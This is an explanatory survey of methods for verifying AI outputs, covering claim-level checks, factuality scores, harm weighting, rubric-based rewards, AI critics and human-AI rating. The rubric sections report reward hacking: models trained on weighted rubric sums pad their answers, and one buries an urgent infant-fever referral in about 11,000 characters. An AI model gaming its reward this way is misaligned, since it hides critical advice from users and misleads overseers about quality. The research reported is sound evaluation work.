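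Whole-solution judges can also be too lenient about gaps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a check in which 10 of a verifier's 13 mistakes were accepting a solution that left out an important step. Checking the written steps one by one may not catch such a gap unless the checker also tests whether each step follows from the previous ones.

### Checking a few important claims

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, check neither every step nor the whole solution. A model writes 32 solutions to a problem and lists five claims for each that the answer depends on. In a separate call for each solution, the same model sees only the problem and the claims, and looks for a decisive flaw in each claim. If a fraction $s$ of the claims survive, the solution gets a weight of

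$$r = s^5$$

The method adds up the weights of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. One refuted claim reduces a solution's weight from 1 to 0.33, and two reduce it to 0.08. Suppose five solutions agree on a wrong answer, each with one refuted claim, while three agree on the right answer with no refuted claims. The wrong answer's total is 1.6 and the right answer's is 3.0, so the method picks the right answer even though fewer solutions gave it.

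This rule penalizes refuted claims more than the mean does but less than the product, which would give zero weight to any solution with a refuted claim. Checking five claims instead of 40 steps also leaves fewer chances for false flags. At a false-flag rate of 5% per claim, 77% of correct solutions would have none of their five claims flagged, and most of the others would lose only part of their weight. However, the check misses any error that affects none of the five claims.

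Xu and colleagues compared the method with a majority vote over 64 solutions, which uses the same number of model calls. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four sets of hard problems.

| Model | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2026 | CMIMC 2025 | Apex-shortlist | Change in text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | +12.1 | +7.6 | +11.9 | +7.1 | 22% to 48% more |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.4 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +3.4 | 36% to 40% less |
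| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.4 | +2.7 | +5.0 | +3.9 | 22% to 24% less |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.5 | +2.6 | 0% to 15% less |

Claim checking helped Gemma most, although it also made that model generate more text. It helped Qwen3.5-27B least, because that model's majority vote was already above 90% on three of the four sets. The method can't help when every solution is wrong. In tests with GPT-OSS-20B, when the majority was wrong but at least one solution had the right answer, it recovered that answer about 37% of the time.

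The gain comes from checking the claims. Asking GPT-OSS-20B to list claims made its individual solutions slightly worse, but weighting the solutions by the claims that passed the checks added 4.5 to 7.0 points over an unweighted vote on the same solutions. Three claims worked better than one on all four sets, and five worked better than three on all but one set. Changing the number of claims also changes the exponent in the formula, so this test doesn't show which change mattered.

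These results show that checking claims is often a better use of compute than collecting more votes. Xu and colleagues didn't compare claim checking with judging whole solutions. A direct test would use the same 32 checking calls to judge each solution as a whole.

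## Do itemised checks give reliable overall ratings of open-ended work?

The claim checks on maths problems only had to favour one final answer over another, and a program could then confirm which was right. A research report, a code review or an agent's session usually has no final answer that a program can confirm. Whoever checks its parts must decide which parts to check, how much each one matters and whether good parts can make up for bad ones, so the same set of checks can produce very different totals.

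### Counting supported claims

FActScore (2023) splits a biography written by a language model into short statements, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024), a successor, searches Google instead and rewrites vague statements before checking them. Both try to turn everything in a text into claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to its being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, so one fact can count several times in the total.

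Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could confirm or refute, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. A language model reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so that it can replace "he" with a name. The method then searches Google for each claim, and another model decides whether the results support it. If a response contains $C$ claims and the search supports $S$ of them, the score is

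$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims in the responses to that kind of task. The $R$ term penalizes answers that avoid errors by saying little. With $K = 16$, an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.62, while an answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.40. For a reader who needed only those four facts, this ranking is wrong.

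Human annotators preferred the claims VeriScore extracted to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. They also checked 320 claims against the search results, which supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 unsettled. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, but only about 6% of the unsupported claims in this sample conflicted with the evidence. A low score may therefore mean that a text contains many errors or that its claims are hard to look up.

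### Nine true claims and one dangerous one

Suppose two answers about ibuprofen each contain ten claims. Both correctly state that it is a drug, that it relieves pain, lowers fever and reduces inflammation, that it comes as tablets, liquid and gel, and that chemists at Boots developed it. They differ in the last two claims:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Where Boots is from | Britain (true) | France (false) |
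| Whether dogs can take ibuprofen | It is safe for them (false) | It is poisonous to them (true) |
| Share of claims supported | 90% | 90% |
| Share weighted by possible harm | 15% | 98% |

Answer A could kill a dog, yet a plain count rates the answers equally. The last row uses the formula from Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, a method for checking veterinary answers against the passages they cite. A language model rates each claim's potential harm $w$ from 1 to 5, meaning how much damage could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. With $v = 1$ for a supported claim and 0 for any other, the score is

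$$1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}\,(1 - v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426$$

The exponent makes one claim at level 5 count as much as about 50 claims at level 1. The example assumes the claim about dogs is at level 5 and all the others are at level 1.

Even this score can hide a serious error if the text is long enough. Adding 41 more trivial true claims to answer A would raise its score from 15% to 50%. Kartáč and colleagues also define an absolute score, which adds up the unsupported harm without dividing by the total, so padding can't reduce it. The weights are also uncertain. Three veterinary students or practitioners annotated each of 4,068 claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.47 on potential harm, compared with 0.62 on whether the passages supported the claim. The automatic scores still correlated highly with the experts' judgements.

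A stricter approach rejects a text if any claim in it is false. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes its rule in incompatible ways, as a majority vote over the parts of a claim in one passage and as rejection of the whole claim if any part is refuted in another. A claim with two true parts and one false part would be accepted under the majority vote but rejected under the stricter rule.

### How splitting changes the verdict

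Splitting a compound claim into parts can help because strong evidence for two parts may otherwise lead a checker to miss evidence against the third. But splitting may also lose or distort part of the claim. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested three splitting methods with checkers of different strength. It combined the parts' scores using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra influence. Parts scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.42, so the claim falls below the pass mark of 0.5.

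The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts. Guessing gives 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built for fact-checking.

| Texts | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore's method | Wice's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
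| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting mostly helped the weakest checker, whose accuracy was close to chance. The same splits lowered MiniCheck's accuracy on the Wikipedia claims by 3 to 9 points. FActScore's method splits most finely, into nearly nine parts per ChatGPT answer, and it did worst in three of the four rows. Hu and colleagues explain that each part is easier to check, but every additional part adds another chance of a bad search or a badly worded claim.

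In some cases, splitting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Some splits dropped a cause or a contrast that connected two statements. Others left a phrase like "this event" with nothing to refer to, repeated the same fact or changed the meaning. FActScore's method tended to split too finely, and VeriScore's tended to leave things out. Having a model find and correct such faults raised the accuracy of FActScore's method with GPT-4o-mini from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. Much of the damage therefore came from poor splits, which better models should make less often.

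Other tests also gave mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and didn't consistently help specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions reduced performance, mainly because some questions distracted the model from the central fact. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that the evidence matters as much as the split. On one dataset, splitting raised the F1 score by about 6 points when each part had its own evidence, but made almost no difference when all parts shared the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting without evidence matched to each part lowered the score by nearly 7 points.

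A more favourable test comes from the job site Indeed. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini extract and check the relevant claims one by one within a single call, instead of answering one general question. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 10.0 points on four criteria but fell on two others, from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. The researchers attribute these drops to outdated human labels and report that a review confirmed 67 such labels. With about 476 examples per criterion, the drops amount to roughly 105 judgements, so those 67 labels explain at most about two thirds of the decline.

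### Rubrics and their weights

Factual support is only one part of quality. A rubric can also cover whether a report answers the question, considers the alternatives and warns of the risks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a good reference answer to work from. They compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, a judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks:

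$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for one that requires avoiding a known pitfall. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole list with its labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

Consider an invented rubric for a parent who writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which needs urgent medical attention:

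| Criteria | Weight | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby for urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Three important points | 0.7 each | All three | Two |
| Four optional tips | 0.3 each | All four | None |
| Score | | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The long reply scores higher even though it omits the urgent referral, the only advice that matters. For the short reply to score higher, the first criterion would need a weight above 1.9, and a rubric with more tips would require a larger weight. A veto would solve this by giving zero to any reply without the urgent referral, but then one mistake by the judge on that criterion would reduce a good reply's score to zero.

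Criteria can also overlap. If two of the optional tips were both about fluids, a single sentence could earn credit for both. An error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score. If the criteria reward avoiding faults, a reply can earn that credit by saying nothing. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an empty reply scores 0.4 if faults carry 40% of the total weight.

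Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using either fixed weights for the rubric criteria or a judge that weighed them itself, and the judge's weighing gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle. One comparison used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training on a judge's plain rating gave a score of 23.9%, and training on ratings that compared each response with a reference answer gave 31.7%. Letting the judge weigh a rubric gave 35.9% when a model had written the rubric from a reference answer, 34.8% when people had written it and 32.0% when a model had written it without a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the trained models may partly have learned what it scores highly. That would not easily explain the separate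 gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

### Checking items and checking totals

HealthBench and PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, both compared an automatic grader's verdicts on individual criteria with those of human experts. High agreement means the grader applies each criterion much as an expert would, but it doesn't show that the total score is reliable, because the experts take the list of criteria and their weights as given.

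Gunjal and colleagues tested overall ratings more directly. They took answers that practitioners had approved, made worse versions of them and measured how often a judge rated the approved answer higher. Giving the judge a rubric improved its accuracy at every model size, and small judges improved most. The edited answers probably had more obvious faults than answers in real comparisons do, so this is good evidence that a rubric helps a judge notice faults, but weaker evidence that it helps when two answers are close in quality.

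*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far item scores and overall quality can diverge once a model is trained on the total score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the item scores as the reward. An AI judge then graded the model on *coverage*, the score on detailed HealthBench criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

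| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without vetoes | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

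With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. Two AI judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

The problem was visible in the reward before any training. Mentioning an item without analysing it raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the same change as from a harmless paraphrase. When the right decision is difficult for a model, it can therefore get a higher reward by adding easy material.

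ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If a group has three criteria and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first two, meeting the third adds only a quarter of the group's weight on average. This reduces the reward for meeting isolated easy criteria. But the group scores are still added together, so extra material is still rewarded, and answers from the model trained with ProRubric remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

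The table suggests that strict vetoes weren't the main reason for the improvement. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, about the variation between training runs, and partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups. In all the successful methods, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone. None of them restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, which suggests that the data didn't cause the drop.

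The effect also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. They report that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had already found that judges without a rubric preferred the original model, and that it attributed this to rubrics that left out important failures, an explanation compatible with the one above.

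### Better lists of faults, uncertain verdicts

An itemised list may help human judges find faults without making their overall verdicts more accurate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings.

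CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. People who edited its critiques wrote fuller reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

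The critic had a setting that rewarded longer lists of problems, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best ratings for training. In another test, contractors reviewed answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but in which the critic claimed to find a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater examined flawless-rated answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. Because the critic had selected the cases in the first group, the comparison can't separate its skill at choosing suspicious answers from its effect on the raters.

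The decisive test was whether people with the critic could tell working programs from broken ones. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers had hidden tests that showed which programs worked, while the raters could not run the code or write their own tests. Raters with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and noted that such measurements are very noisy.

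This leaves open whether the critic improves overall ratings. A modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Any benefit may also be smaller than the increase in bugs found, because a rater must still decide which reported bugs are real and whether they would make the program fail. An invented bug can lead a rater to reject a program that works.

### Dividing the judging between people and AI

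*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found a clearer gain from having people judge only the cases where the AI's confidence was low. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI rater split the sentence into claims, searched for evidence, rated each claim and gave an overall verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the majority verdict became its rating. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority.

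The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among people. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating when its confidence exceeded 62% and used the human vote for the other 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. The method works because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people.

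The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. Showing search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy on the correctly judged sentences to 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, because they relied on it too much. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this overreliance, but didn't improve accuracy where the AI was right.

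Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the human votes were made with search results and quotations. By a later round, the pool of raters had become more practised, and unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

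The study covered only single sentences, which careful raters could label correctly. It gives good reason to show people evidence before verdicts, but it didn't test how people would combine many such judgements into a rating of a whole report.

### When adding up works

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clear gain from splitting an overall judgement of agent tasks into three criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at tasks in Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. The criteria were whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. The model picked the successful attempt 75.2% to 76.4% of the time using a single criterion, and 78.3% of the time using the average of all three.

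Some of this gain probably comes from averaging more scores, since repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The three criteria did slightly better than that, which suggests that asking different questions also helps.

The method also uses more of the judge's information. Instead of taking the single most likely score, it averages all possible scores according to the probability the model gives them:

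$$\text{score} = \sum_{g} p(g)\,\phi(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of score level $g$ and $\phi(g)$ is its numerical value. In one pair of attempts, an ordinary judge on a five-point scale gave equal scores in 88 of 100 runs and favoured the correct attempt in the other 12. The averaged score on a 20-point scale favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have produced about 56 correct choices, so the finer score did contain useful information, but it also expressed preferences that were often wrong.

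Using this method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%, so the method captured a little over a third of the possible gain. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that many of the scores, and the margins between the two best attempts, are tightly clustered, and that an agent's log may omit the final state of its files. It instead has AI models propose checks and run them in the environment the agent left behind. An ordinary program then computes the verdict from the results, so no model can award a pass by itself.

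Simple sums have a longer record in psychology. In 1979, Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reviewed evidence on predicting outcomes such as students' grades. It reported that statistical formulas predicted better than experts' intuition, even when nobody had optimized their weights, and that equal weights worked well. The formula in one of his examples, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026), subtracted how often a couple argued from how often they had sex. The result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and positive for 28 of 30 happy ones.

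The reason is partly mathematical. If $n$ items are independent and on the same scale, the correlation between an equally weighted sum and the correctly weighted one is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

where the $w_i$ are the correct weights. For two items with correct weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.98, so equal weights lose almost nothing. For ten items, one with a weight of 10 and the rest with a weight of 1, it falls to 0.58. That is close to the situation in the ibuprofen example, where one claim mattered far more than the other nine.

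Equal weighting also requires each item to have some validity as a predictor and the items to be on comparable scales, according to Daniel Kahneman's summary, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (2013). Researchers can test validity when they have outcomes such as grades or divorces to compare with the predictions. The checklist item "Ibuprofen is a drug" has no such validity, because nearly every answer about ibuprofen would include or imply it.

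The outcome must also be one in which strengths can make up for weaknesses. Good grades can compensate for a mediocre test score, but advice about fluids can't compensate for a missed referral. And the students and couples weren't changing their behaviour to raise the sum, whereas training changes a language model's behaviour to raise it, over hundreds of updates, and favours whichever items are easiest to satisfy. Kwok and colleagues mostly avoided this pressure by using their score to choose among a few finished attempts. When they trained on it, for mathematics, they kept the final-answer check in the reward, and the model needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

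Dawes compared formulas with experts who relied on intuition, whereas the rubric studies compared a formula with a judge who had the same list of criteria. The results are compatible because a list can improve on intuition alone, and a judge who has read the list can still weigh the items better than a fixed sum does.
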